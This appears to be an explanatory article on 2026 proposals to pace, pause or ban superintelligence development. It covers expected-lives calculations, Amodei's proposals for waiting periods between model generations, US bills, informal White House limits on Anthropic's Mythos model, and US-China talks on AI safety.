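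Both sides could use a rough calculation to weigh the harm of delay. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, or nearly 4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about four percentage points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put that chance at 10%. If a 27-year delay removed the risk completely, it would save about as many expected lives as it lost.

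The result depends heavily on the assumptions. People who put the risk at 1% would accept a delay of less than three years. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that other countries would wait too.

That last assumption is the hardest to defend. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he could risk being wrong about the Soviet Union because he still had nuclear weapons. A country that stopped developing AI alone would have no such reassurance if it believed superintelligence would determine who won.

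This fear is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker objection to a treaty that every major developer joins and others can verify. It also depends on the assumption that the winner could control what it built.

### Pacing and prohibition in 2026

Amodei proposed in September that companies slow the improvement of AI models enough for safety work to keep up, though he added that progress "will still seem fast". This kind of pacing would slow development but not set a point at which it must stop.

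His second essay, published on 30 November, described how the law might do this. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), one idea was to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees from work on its models' abilities to work on alignment and safety.

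Suppose a company takes six months to develop each generation of models. If it stopped all work on the next generation for 90 days after each one, a generation would take nine months, and the company would produce four in three years instead of six. People would have more time to test each model, but the company would still eventually reach every level of ability, including superintelligence. In practice the delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models.

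Setting a pace for AI development also requires a way to measure it. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring how well its models predict text before they receive further training. The measure, called perplexity, is the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing among, so a lower figure means better prediction. Unlike a cap on computing operations, it would reflect progress from more efficient training. But it would miss abilities that a model gains in later training, which include much of what makes an agent dangerous.

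Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, according to Common Dreams. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to show others how to behave responsibly, and so encourages them to race too.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Unlike the prohibition called for in the Statement on Superintelligence, a permanent ban would have no conditions for lifting it, though a later Congress could repeal it. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

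The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, falls between pacing AI development and prohibiting it. Transformer reports that the bill would let the government suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would work only if officials recognised the danger in time.

### The American government's response

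Trump has rejected a general slowdown. According to VOA, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also called for care. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #176 Part 2* that Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said in the summer that a central agency to approve new models was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

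The government has nevertheless slowed the release of particular models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities and because the White House feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government too. No specific law gave the White House the authority to block the model. Anthropic could have refused, but that risked worsening its relations with the administration. In September the leading technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that no court could enforce. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, describes it as "morally binding".

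Such informal control may stop an obviously dangerous release, but it is a poor basis for an international agreement because foreign governments could not tell in advance what the United States would restrict or whether the next president would do the same.

### Talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping urged that AI remain under human control when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen, where they would share testing methods and create a direct line for reporting serious incidents. Officials called it a dialogue on "superintelligence", but the administration uses that word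 for AI in general.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has a written text that other countries can quote, though it lacks inspectors.

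Keeping humans involved in military decisions is also a much narrower aim than preventing superintelligence. Bessent told CNBC in the same interview that the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race. Three days before the summit, the US government tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing opposed the new rules.

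Scher and colleagues, who did not expect governments to adopt their whole treaty at once, describe a staged version that begins with exchanges of information and steps to build confidence. A hotline for AI incidents could be one such step. But the American and Chinese governments would still have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and by the end of November neither had publicly offered to do so. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
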